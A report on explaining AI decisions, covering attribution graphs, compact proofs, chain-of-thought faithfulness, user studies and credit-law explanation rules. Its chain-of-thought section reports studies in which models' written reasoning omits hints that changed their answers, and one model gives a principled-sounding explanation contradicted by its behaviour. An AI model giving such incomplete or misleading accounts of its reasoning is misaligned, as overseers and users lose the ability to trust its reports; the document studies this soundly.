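The diagram of the 150 parts is an *attribution graph*, a chart of the steps behind one output, with links showing how strongly each step influenced the next. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had already made such graphs for a commercial system, though from different building blocks. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

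Ameisen and colleagues first train a substitute for the model's neurons. The substitute has many more units than the model has neurons, but only a few are active at a time, so each unit is more likely to stand for something recognisable, such as Texas. They call these units "features", which here does not mean input variables. When the substitute replaced the neurons in an 18-layer test model, the model chose the same next word as before for half of the test prompts. For each prompt they study, they add *error nodes* that correct the remaining differences. The outputs then match exactly, but nobody can interpret the error nodes.

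The strength of a link is the activity of the source unit multiplied by the weight connecting that unit to the next. A full graph can have millions of links, so a program removes the weaker ones. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and 80% of the explained behaviour. The graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, so a researcher then groups related units by hand to draw a readable diagram.

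Lindsey and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, using a substitute with 30 million units. They asked the model to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In the graph, units for Dallas activated units for Texas, which combined with units for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. To test the route through Texas, they suppressed the Texas units in the real model and activated units for California instead, and the model answered "Sacramento".

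The swap is good evidence that the Texas step affects the answer. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, caution that changing a circuit and seeing the behaviour change supports a claim about the prompts tested. Such a result does not show that the circuit is the only mechanism or that it will work the same way on new prompts.

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is a rough personal judgement, and the examples they published are successes. They write that even in these cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs also treat attention as fixed, so they show what information moved from one word to another but not why it moved.

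Making the graphs has since become easier. In May 2025, Anthropic released software for models with public weights (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*). *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a program that uses a language model to label and group the units in a graph. Its tests cover one model and 15 reference graphs, and its grouping ignores how the units influence each other, which human analysts rely on. Automatic labelling saves time but doesn't recover what the graph leaves out.

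### Judging an explanation by a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) scores an explanation of a model by what it helps prove about the model's accuracy. A program takes the model's weights and the explanation, and returns a proven minimum for the accuracy. A good explanation should make the proof short and the minimum close to the model's real accuracy.

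The paper's test case was a one-layer network that picks the largest number in a list. Suppose each list has four numbers from 0 to 63. Running the network on all 16.8 million possible lists would prove its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works. Suppose a researcher then finds that the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. In a proof, the researcher could check that each number attracts more attention than every smaller one and that the network copies all 64 numbers correctly. The first check takes 2,016 comparisons.

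The shorter proof has to assume that everything the explanation ignores pushes the model towards a wrong answer. An accurate explanation ignores little that matters, so the guaranteed accuracy stays close to the real accuracy, but a poor one may make the guarantee too low to be useful. Adversarial removal also considers the worst case, but it relies on a search that can miss that case, while a proof has to cover it.

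The 2024 experiments gave preliminary evidence that more understanding led to shorter proofs, and that tighter guarantees were associated with more faithful explanations. The main obstacle was many small errors with no pattern. Each is harmless, but a proof that assumes the worst about all of them gives only a weak guarantee. The researchers also learned nothing new about the network from the proofs.

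*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they reward accuracy and simplicity together and can score mechanistic explanations from any other method. That makes them the most rigorous measure described here, but a one-layer network on a toy task is far simpler than Claude 3.5 Haiku. The 2024 paper suggests replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates for typical cases, which might scale better but would not be proofs in the same sense.

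### The model's own written reasoning

Many language models write out a series of steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A chain of thought is much easier to read than an attribution graph, but it is a partial explanation at best, because it does not record the calculations that produced it and may leave out whatever determined the answer.

Researchers usually test this by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a hint that points to one option, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is C. If the model's answer changes to C, the hint caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

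Young used the same six types of hint on 12 models with public weights, asking 498 questions about academic subjects. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It depended more on how developers had trained the model than on the model's size. It also varied with the type of hint, averaging 53.9% for hints that appealed to the user's opinion and 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency.

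These percentages depend partly on who grades the text. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but grading alone can't explain a range as wide as 40% to 90%.

The text the recipient sees also matters. Many systems separate the model's "thinking" from its final answer and may show users only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The hint appeared only in the thinking in 55.4% of them, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who read only the answers would not have seen the hint in about two-thirds of these cases.

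*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that hint tests confuse leaving out a reason with giving a false one. The researchers had three models answer each question many times and measured how often at least one of several explanations mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one small model reached almost 90% with 16 tries, though the other two stayed below 50%. Extra tries made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or in a pattern of black squares.

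This suggests that some explanations are incomplete rather than false. If each explanation had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, at least one of 16 independent explanations would do so about 89% of the time. But 87% of people who read only one explanation would not learn what had changed the answer they received.

The problem also appears without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) includes cases in which a model takes a clearly illogical step and continues as if it were sound. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when asked to grade its own reasoning in a separate conversation, flagged an illogical step in all 13 confirmed cases. Qwen 72B, a weaker model, did so in three of ten. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared texts in which a model reached opposite answers to the same question. Their reasoning was 96% as similar as that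 of texts that reached the same answer, and only GPT-4o's reasoning changed significantly with its answer. If nearly the same steps can precede either answer, they can't fully explain why the model gave one of them.

The best case for written explanations is that they help people predict what a model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other language models, standing in for human readers, then predicted the decision for a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. Mayne and colleagues calculated

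gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain would be 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%, so the explanation would have removed 30% of the errors. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations by other models that gave the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This is some evidence that models have information about themselves that an outside observer lacks.

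However, 5–15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation was a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve.

Tools that read a model's internal activity did worse on a related test. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected surprising behaviour from ordinary conversations and found what caused it by editing the prompts. For instance, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once after the researchers renamed the variables "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Another language model then predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour, with or without help from one of three tools that describe internal activity.

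None of the tools improved the predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour but hardly ever linked them. One tool, which translates internal activity into sentences, stated the cause explicitly for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The two studies used different models and different questions, so they do not show that written explanations are generally better. Karvonen and colleagues also did not test attribution graphs, which are designed to show causes.

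### What each method offers a reader

| Method | What it covers | What it omits | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Every calculation, for every input | What any of the numbers mean | Nobody without further analysis |
| Parameter decomposition | Most of the internal weights of a small model, as about 10,000 parts | The rules by which the parts interact | Specialists |
| Attribution graph | Some of the steps behind one output, with useful results for about a quarter of prompts | Why attention moved information, and whatever falls into the error nodes | Specialists who have learned the software; others can follow a simplified diagram |
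| Compact proof | The minimum accuracy of a whole network, so far a toy one | The reason for any particular answer, unless the reader also studies the explanation behind the proof | Specialists can follow the proof, and most people can understand the guarantee |
| Written reasoning | Some of the considerations behind one answer, from any model that writes them out | Influences that the text does not mention | Anyone who knows the subject |

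A bank that uses a language model could combine two of these methods. The customer would read the written reasoning, and a specialist would use an attribution graph to check whether the steps inside the model matched the text. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs can sometimes reveal reasoning that does not appear in a model's responses. But the graphs are useful for only about a quarter of prompts, so the specialist would often have nothing to compare the text with.

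## What the recipient understands from an explanation

An attribution graph may help a specialist find a flaw in a language model and mean nothing to the bank's customer. Much simpler explanations have the same problem. The graph in which asthma lowered the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia takes seconds to read and helped the developers correct their model. A patient with asthma might conclude from the same graph that her condition protects her. A nurse operating the system may understand the graph but needs to know whether to trust this patient's low score before sending her home. If the patient then died at home and her family sued, a judge would want to know whether the hospital had any reason to doubt the score.

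The patient misreads the graph because she doesn't know how hospitals treat people with asthma. The nurse and the judge could understand every detail of the graph and still lack what they need to make their decisions.

### Who the explanations are for

Gunning and colleagues describe end users as the people who depend on a system's output, but say that others need explanations too, often at different stages of the system's development and use. They leave open whether systems should tailor explanations to particular users and take account of what those users don't know.

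In DARPA's later account, Turek places three groups along a timeline from the first design, through testing and regulatory review, to use in the field. Developers include the AI experts who build and debug the system and the task specialists who test it. They need fine detail because they use explanations to change the system. End users, who may work in fields such as defence, medicine, law or finance, need explanations that help them make decisions and justify them afterwards. Policymakers and regulators need to know whether the system's patterns of decisions are defensible and its decisions meet the rules.

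At the bank, these groups would be the model's developers, the loan officers and the financial regulator. The applicant is harder to place. She depends on the decision, so she fits the 2019 description of an end user, but Gunning and colleagues' examples are all people who work with such systems or oversee them. She also differs from Turek's end users, who need to justify their own actions, because she wants the bank to justify its decision. A patient is hard to place for the same reasons.

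Different groups can sometimes use the same explanation for different purposes. Turek describes a tool from Rutgers University and GE Healthcare for an algorithm that checks medical images for a collapsed lung. The tool explains each result by showing training examples with and without the condition. Developers can use the examples to check the algorithm, and radiologists can use them to understand a particular result. In a user study, radiologists predicted the algorithm's answers better than they predicted the condition. They had evidently learned how the algorithm behaves, which is what a developer wants from an explanation, but a radiologist also has to recognise when the algorithm is wrong.

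### One refusal, two recipients

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) includes the recipient in its definition of an explanation: information that helps a representative of a target group understand an *explanandum*, the thing to be explained, in a given context and for a given goal. The representative has the background knowledge and the capacity to process information that are typical of the group.

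The running example is a smart coffee machine, whose explanations could be aimed at consumers, maintenance workers and software developers. Bob tries several times to order a coffee at the machine and gives up. Later, he learns from his phone app that the order failed because the machine was still being cleaned. The explanation therefore comes from a system other than the coffee machine, and he receives it in a different context from the failed order.

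The same definition applies to the applicant whom the bank refused because she scored 4 on its points table and needed 5.

| | The applicant | The bank's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Target group | People whom the bank has refused | Staff who maintain the model |
| Thing to be explained | Why she scored 4 and not 5 | Why one missed payment costs a point |
| Context | A letter that she reads at home a week later | A review of the model, with the old loan records to hand |
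| Goal | To decide what to change before applying again | To decide whether the points table needs correcting |
| Suitable information | "You missed one payment in the past twelve months. Without it, you would have scored 5 and we would have approved the loan." | How often past borrowers with no, one, or two or more missed payments repaid, and how many borrowers there were of each kind |

If the bank swapped the two messages, the developer would learn nothing about whether the deduction is justified. The applicant would receive repayment rates and still have to work out what they meant for her. Each message would give either of them information, but it is an explanation only for its intended recipient.

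Leue and colleagues include the recipient's understanding in their definition of "explainability", so a printout that nobody in the target group can follow is not an explanation. On the stricter reading of the 2019 article, the same printout could be a full explanation with low interpretability for that group. This reading makes the problem easier to identify, since the bank already has the account and only has to present it better. The 2026 definition has a different advantage, which is that developers can't claim to have explained a system without specifying to whom and for what purpose.

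Leue and colleagues later tighten the definition so that the information must also be "provably correct" and contribute measurably to the representative's understanding. They want to exclude explanations based on false information, which could defeat goals such as trust. But the tighter definition would also exclude a LIME formula that only approximates a black box, however much it helped someone. The letter to the applicant would count only once somebody had measured whether it helped people like her.

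Leue and colleagues consider provable correctness achievable because engineers build such systems from models. This is reasonable for the coffee machine, whose designers specified when it cleans itself. But a neural network is trained on old records, and nobody wrote a readable specification from which to deduce the reasons for its decisions. Leue and colleagues also haven't tested their definition on users. They checked their requirements against two imagined scenes in city traffic.

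Even a well-chosen target group can contain people with very different knowledge. The bank's refused applicants might include an accountant and someone who has never borrowed before. In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) include the recipient's understanding in "explainability". They argue that this understanding falls on a continuous range, rather than models simply dividing into black boxes and transparent ones, and that a person's place on the range depends partly on what they already know. In Zhong's terms, the bank's sense-giving could be the same for both applicants while their sense-reading is quite different.

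Sokol and Flach also distinguish two kinds of understanding. A *functional* understanding of a light switch is knowing that flipping it turns on the bulb. A *structural* understanding also includes knowing that the bulb lights because the switch closes a circuit and the current heats the filament. Functional understanding is enough to operate the light, while structural understanding also helps with other circuits. The refused applicant needs only a functional understanding of the points table, but a developer who has to repair it needs a structural one.

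### An experiment with a music recommender

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues studied how much people without technical training can learn about a system's structure. The 17 participants were aged 19 to 34, and none had a background in computer science. The aim was to find which explanations gave them the best *mental model*, the internal picture of how a system works that a person uses to predict what it will do.

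The experiment varied two properties of explanations. *Soundness*, or "nothing but the truth", is how truthfully each part of an explanation describes the system, which other authors call faithfulness. *Completeness*, or "the whole truth", is how much of the system the explanation describes. An explanation is less sound if it uses a simpler model to explain a complicated one, and less complete if it describes only some of the model's reasoning.

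The system recommended songs. Each participant named five artists for an imagined playlist, and the system searched the records of about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for the 15 people with the most similar taste. It chose 20 more artists from those people's favourites. It then trained 100 decision trees to separate songs that the 15 people played from songs played by listeners who shared none of their artists. The trees used features such as tempo, loudness and energy. Finally, the system ran popular songs by the 20 artists through the trees and recommended the eight it was most certain the participant would like.

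Participants listened to their playlists with explanations on paper in front of them. Everyone received a list of the features the system could use, but the rest of the explanation depended on their group.

| Group | Explanation of each song | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| High soundness, high completeness | A sample of the 100 real trees | All 15 similar listeners, the system's certainty and a flow chart of the whole process |
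| Medium soundness, medium completeness | One tree that imitated the 100 | Ten similar listeners and the certainty |
| High soundness, low completeness | A sample of the 100 real trees | Five similar listeners |
| Low soundness, high completeness | A single test of one feature, which imitated the 100 trees | All 15 similar listeners, the certainty and the flow chart |

After each song, a researcher asked participants why they thought the system had recommended it. Participants also filled in a questionnaire at the end. Kulesza and colleagues counted each person's correct statements about the system, subtracted the incorrect ones, and converted the result to a score from 0 to 10.

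Participants given the most sound and complete explanations achieved three of the top four scores, and most of those given medium ones scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overload people and the medium ones to strike the best balance. On the questionnaire, only people given the fullest explanations correctly described how the system chose songs. Nobody understood the system perfectly, and the highest score was 8.4.

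Completeness seemed to help more than soundness. Participants in the two high-completeness groups mentioned an average of 5.5 features that the system used, compared with 4.3 for the others. They also mentioned fewer features that it didn't use (4.6 against 6.3). Soundness made almost no difference to these counts, but people who saw the real trees were less likely to understand how the system chose artists. Kulesza and colleagues suspect that the trees took up too much of these participants' attention. They expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail an average of about 7 times, compared with 3.3 times for everyone else. Those who saw the real trees but got little other information had some of the worst mental models.

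The three lowest trust ratings came from participants who had received explanations with very low soundness, based on a single test of one feature. One of them could not see why loudness kept appearing in the explanation while energy and everything else were left out. These three participants were right to doubt their explanations, but they also rated them as incomplete, when they were among the most complete in the study. In general, participants hardly distinguished soundness from completeness. Their ratings for accuracy and for completeness differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale.

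Kulesza and colleagues also report that explanations with very low soundness increased mental demand. Yet the group given these explanations gave the best ratings for benefits minus costs, where the costs included mental demand, effort and frustration. Its ratings were more than three times as positive as those of the two groups with less complete explanations. People may have found the explanations demanding but worth the effort.

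The study was qualitative and very small, with five people in the medium group and four in each of the others. One unusually attentive person could have changed a group's result. The scoring may also have favoured complete explanations, since people who received more information had more true things to repeat. Two researchers agreed well when they both classified a sample of the transcripts, but one of them classified most of the rest alone. No group received an explanation that was both unsound and incomplete, which would have been closest to the one-sentence reasons that commercial music services give.

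Even the "high completeness" explanations were partial. The sheet for one song showed only four of the 100 trees, so nobody could have traced the whole decision. The results therefore don't show how people would cope with a full explanation of such a system.

Kulesza and colleagues suggest reducing soundness but keeping completeness for users who think very sound and complete explanations aren't worth reading. This seems doubtful, given how little people trusted the least sound explanations. It would be worse advice for a bank. A listener loses little by believing a wrong reason for a song recommendation, but a rejected loan applicant might spend a year correcting something that played no part in the decision.

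### How much detail people want

More than a decade later, Anik and Bunt (2026) asked a similar question in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* about explanations of a system's training data. These describe, for instance, why the data was collected, what it contains and which uses it suits. A 22-year-old applicant might like to know, for example, that hardly any of the bank's old loans went to people under 25.

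The study had 32 participants and compared short summaries with detailed explanations that covered the same core content in more depth. Some versions displayed everything at once, while others used *progressive disclosure*, in which readers open further information when they want it. Participants used the explanations to assess AI systems, then completed questionnaires and interviews.

Detailed explanations increased people's trust in the system and their sense that it was fair and that they understood it. Participants preferred these explanations even though they required more mental effort. Progressive disclosure did not reliably reduce the effort, but it made people feel they had learned more. *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), a workshop paper about the study, reports an average effort of 3.5 on a seven-point scale for detailed explanations and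 describes this as moderate.

*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), the project page on Anik's website, conflicts with the published abstract and the workshop paper. It reports that progressive disclosure kept the effort of reading detailed explanations close to that of reading summaries, and that people preferred the summaries. The abstract and the workshop paper agree with each other on both points, so they are more reliable.

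These results seem to support Kulesza's, since participants in both studies valued detail more than designers might expect. But Anik and Bunt mostly measured how people felt. To test understanding, they asked participants to describe each system's advantages and disadvantages, and judged how accurate these critiques were. They acknowledge in the workshop paper that this is a weak test, because someone can list plausible strengths and weaknesses without understanding much. People also drew different but defensible conclusions from the same information.

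Anik and Bunt therefore warn of an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. Their participants read some parts of the detailed explanations and overlooked others, perhaps choosing parts that confirmed their first impressions. Summaries sometimes left people uncertain or doubtful. That could be a failure of the summary, but doubt may be the right response if a system's training data has gaps. None of the participants had to make a decision with real consequences, so the study can't show whether the extra trust would have led them to make bad decisions.

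How an explainer reduces detail may matter more than how much detail there is. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, studied people reading explanations made up of logical steps. Grouping details improved understanding, and removing them reduced mental effort. For example, a bank's letter to an applicant might group twelve monthly payment records as "one missed payment in the past year", which loses little information. If the letter instead leaves out the payment history and mentions only her income, it is easier to read but may mislead her.

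According to Turek, DARPA's user studies found that the effort of interpreting an explanation can make people worse at their task.

### Filling in what an explanation leaves out

Every participant in the music experiment assumed at some point that the system used information it did not have, such as the tone of a singer's voice, even though they all had a complete list of its features. One woman who had already read the list several times asked whether the computer took lyrics into account, and she had to read it again before deciding that it probably didn't.

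People make similar mistakes about how a model uses its features. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) is about *over-interpretation*, in which recipients infer things from an explanation that it doesn't contain. The paper cites the group's earlier user research, in which lay people who saw only what would change a prediction often inferred how much each feature had contributed to it. An explanation that is easy to understand can make this worse, because people confidently apply it to questions it doesn't cover.

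In their example, a model predicts that a man is at high risk of a heart attack. A list of feature contributions puts cholesterol first, followed by blood pressure and exercise. He may conclude that lowering his cholesterol would be enough, although the list doesn't show what would happen if he did. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change that would alter the prediction, such as lower blood pressure combined with more exercise. If he saw only this explanation, he might decide that cholesterol hardly mattered.

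The approved car loan applicant could easily make the same mistake. Under model A, she has 5 points and needs 3, and the Shapley value of her deposit is 1.5. She could subtract 1.5 from 5, get 3.5, and conclude that she doesn't need the deposit, but the bank would refuse her without it.

Xuan and colleagues propose giving people two explanations, each chosen to prevent a misunderstanding the other is likely to cause. The bank could also tell her that she would have scored 2 without a deposit, and that it refuses anyone with that score. Alone, this might suggest that the deposit was the main reason for her approval, but the Shapley values correct that impression by giving more weight to her income.

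A good pair should meet four conditions. The second explanation should add something new, it may give a broader or closer view, it should not repeat much of the first, and the two should share enough context for people to connect them. Decision rules and counterfactuals overlap too much, because both describe which feature values lead to which result. A counterfactual for one person and a ranking of features across all customers have too little in common. Xuan and colleagues express the balance as

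information gain = *H*(*Y*) − *I*(*X*; *Y*),

where *H*(*Y*) is the amount of understandable information in the second explanation and *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the amount that both explanations contain. Suppose the bank simply counts facts. The sentence about the deposit contains three: the model uses the deposit, the score without it would be 2, and a score of 2 means refusal. The Shapley values already contain the first, so the gain is 3 − 1 = 2. A gain of 3 would not necessarily be better, since two explanations with nothing in common are hard to combine.

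Counting facts is a crude way to measure information, and Xuan and colleagues don't settle on a single measure. They suggest features such as an explanation's length or the number of new concepts in it, and they expect people to absorb less from each addition as an explanation gets longer.

An alternative is to state what an explanation doesn't cover. For a diabetes prediction, the disclaimer might be that glucose was the most important factor for this patient but not necessarily for others. Xuan and colleagues think disclaimers can help, but no list could cover everything an explanation omits, and a long one would overwhelm people. The case of the woman who asked about lyrics slightly supports their view, since she had the correct information and still had to look for it again.

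They have not yet tested whether their proposed remedy, paired explanations, reduces mistakes more than disclaimers do, and they recognise that complicated pairs could reduce trust and increase mental effort. A pair also leaves gaps. The car loan applicant would still not know how model A treats people with low incomes. She doesn't need to know that for her own loan, but a regulator does.

### Whether knowing about AI helps

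People who know more about AI might get more out of an explanation. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, examined whether AI literacy *moderates* the link between explanations and understanding, meaning that it changes how strong the link is. In May and June 2026, 342 people in South Korea completed an online survey about an AI system they chose. They rated how well the system explained itself, how well they understood it and how much they knew about AI in general.

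Rehman found that people who thought their system explained itself well also tended to report understanding it, and the link was stronger among those with higher AI literacy. An explainability rating one standard deviation higher went with self-reported understanding that was 0.54 standard deviations higher among people with high literacy, 0.35 higher at average literacy and 0.16 higher at low literacy.

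The survey asked people whether they understood their system but didn't test them, and it measured AI literacy the same way. Someone who confidently misunderstood a chatbot would have counted as having high understanding. Rehman also didn't show anyone an explanation or record which kinds of system people had in mind, so the survey can't establish that explanations caused the understanding people reported.

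Overconfidence could account for some of the result, since people who think highly of their AI knowledge might treat the presence of an explanation as a reason to say that they understand. They don't seem to have simply claimed to understand everything. If they had, literacy should have gone with higher reported understanding whether or not the system seemed to explain itself, and Rehman found no significant effect of that kind. The sample was also unusual. Rehman recruited mainly through universities and professional networks, 68% of respondents were between 20 and 30, and three quarters used AI frequently or very frequently. The survey therefore provides little evidence about how well older applicants who have never used a chatbot would understand a refusal from one.

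Rehman recommends that developers combine explanations with support for AI literacy. That may well be sensible, though the survey doesn't show that teaching people about AI would improve their understanding of a particular system.

A test in *INSIGHTS* (2026) gives some evidence that background matters. In it, 103 people studied summaries of models that make predictions from measurements over time, then tried to identify how the models behaved. People given one kind of summary got 77% right and people given the other got 68%, a difference that could be due to chance. Guessing would have given 33%. Graduate students did better than the other participants. This doesn't confirm Rehman's result, because a graduate student may know nothing about AI, but the researchers checked people's answers instead of asking whether they felt they had understood.

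## What law and standards require an explanation to convey

A bank that refuses thousands of applicants can't check what each of them understood. Legislators and courts have instead set rules for how much information a refusal must include and, in some places, how easy it must be to understand.

### Principal reasons in US credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending in the United States, and Congress amended it in 1976 to require lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), these notices are meant to help prevent discrimination and to educate applicants, who can then correct an error or improve their next application. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires notices for some decisions about jobs and insurance, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's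 *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*.

Regulation B, which implements the credit act, requires lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. It isn't enough for a lender to cite its internal standards or tell the applicant that she missed the qualifying score. In the running example, telling the applicant "You scored 4 and needed 5" would be accurate but would break this rule.

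A list of principal reasons is a partial explanation by design. In its official commentary on the regulation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are "not likely to be helpful". The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. Our applicant might learn that her payment history counted against her, but not that she lost one point for it or that one more point would have got her the loan.

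The commentary requires the stated reasons to relate only to factors that the lender's system actually scored, and it doesn't let the lender leave out any principal reason. Listing four reasons may therefore not be enough if a fifth factor was just as important. A lender that marked an applicant down for the age of her car has to tell her so, even if she can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

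Lenders have some freedom in choosing which reasons are principal. The commentary describes two methods and allows others that give similar results. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and the other with the average among all applicants. Suppose the bank's records give these averages for its points table:

| | Income | Years in job | Missed payments |
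|---|---|---|---|
| The refused applicant | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Average of those who just passed | 3.2 | 2.3 | −0.3 |
| Average of all applicants | 3.9 | 2.1 | −0.8 |

She falls furthest short on missed payments when compared with people who narrowly passed (by 0.7 points), and on income when compared with all applicants (by 0.9). Both reasons are true and the bank could lawfully put either first, but the missed payments suggest paying on time for a year, while the income gap suggests earning 10,000 more.

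Neither method guarantees that the applicant can use the reasons to get a loan. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) reports that US lenders typically choose reasons with methods such as SHAP and LIME, and shows that these methods can yield "reasons without recourse", features that an applicant could change without ever getting approval. For example, the bank's points table rules out everyone with two missed payments. A letter to such an applicant could accurately list her low income as a reason, but no pay rise would get her the loan.

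The paper proposes highlighting features that would help the applicant if changed, and warning people when a decision is difficult or impossible to change. This would better serve the notices' educational purpose, but it could not replace the existing list, because a lender must disclose a principal reason even if the applicant can do nothing about it.

### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

EU data protection law is stricter about whether the recipient can understand the explanation. The leading judgment is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her finances too weak.

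The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell CK about the logic behind the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, claiming that a trade secret excused it from telling her more than it already had. It had told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In 2019 a federal court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at her score. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had complied, although it had told her nothing new. CK challenged that decision in a Vienna court, which asked the Court of Justice what such an explanation has to contain.

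The Vienna court also suspected that the information CK had received was false. It showed that she had very good credit standing, yet the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. A court-appointed expert recommended giving her the personal data used, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. This would have been a full explanation of one decision. To let her check it, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores that the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers.

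CK relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The right covers at least decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court held in an earlier case, described in SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), that a credit company's score can itself count as such a decision if the lender gives it a determining role.

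Scholars had disagreed about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation or only a limited right to information. As *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) points out, the regulation explicitly mentions an explanation only in a recital, an introductory statement that guides how courts read a law. The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) grants a genuine right to an explanation. People also have the right to contest an automated decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. Some jurors in the English study wanted explanations in criminal justice for much the same purpose.

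The Court ruled that a company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, and the complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough, for example, to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, like the bank's letter about the missed payment.

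The Court objected to formulas and lists of steps because they are hard to understand, not because they are complete. The bank's points table is technically a formula, but it has three rows and most applicants could follow it, so the judgment probably allows it. A printout of the 2,000-leaf tree would almost certainly not be acceptable.

A counterfactual is easier to understand than the expert's list but harder to check. If Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that a different address would have improved her score, she could not have confirmed it. The Court said the company had to explain any difference between its real assessment and the one it reported to her, but it did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum.

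Trade secrets don't automatically override this right. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret has to give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow this. The authority or court may therefore receive a full explanation while the customer receives a partial one.

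According to SmarterArticles, a newer EU rule, Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive, lets borrowers ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of a credit assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. They can also ask for a human to review the decision. The rule has applied since 20 November 2026. It covers any assessment that involves automated processing, even if a loan officer makes the final decision. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* treats the GDPR as an important guide to what these explanations should contain, but notes that not everyone accepts this.

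### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals with *deployers*, the organisations that use an AI system, and the people affected by their decisions in separate articles, both of which concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as recruitment and assessing creditworthiness, while Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

| | Article 13 | Article 86 |
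|---|---|---|
| Who must provide the information | The provider, such as the supplier of a loan model | The deployer, such as the bank |
| Who receives it | The deployer | The person whom the decision affects |
| What it must convey | Enough to interpret the output and use it appropriately | The AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| Original start date | 2 August 2026 (Annex III) or 2 August 2027 (Annex I) | 2 August 2026 |
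| Current start date | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | 2 August 2026 |

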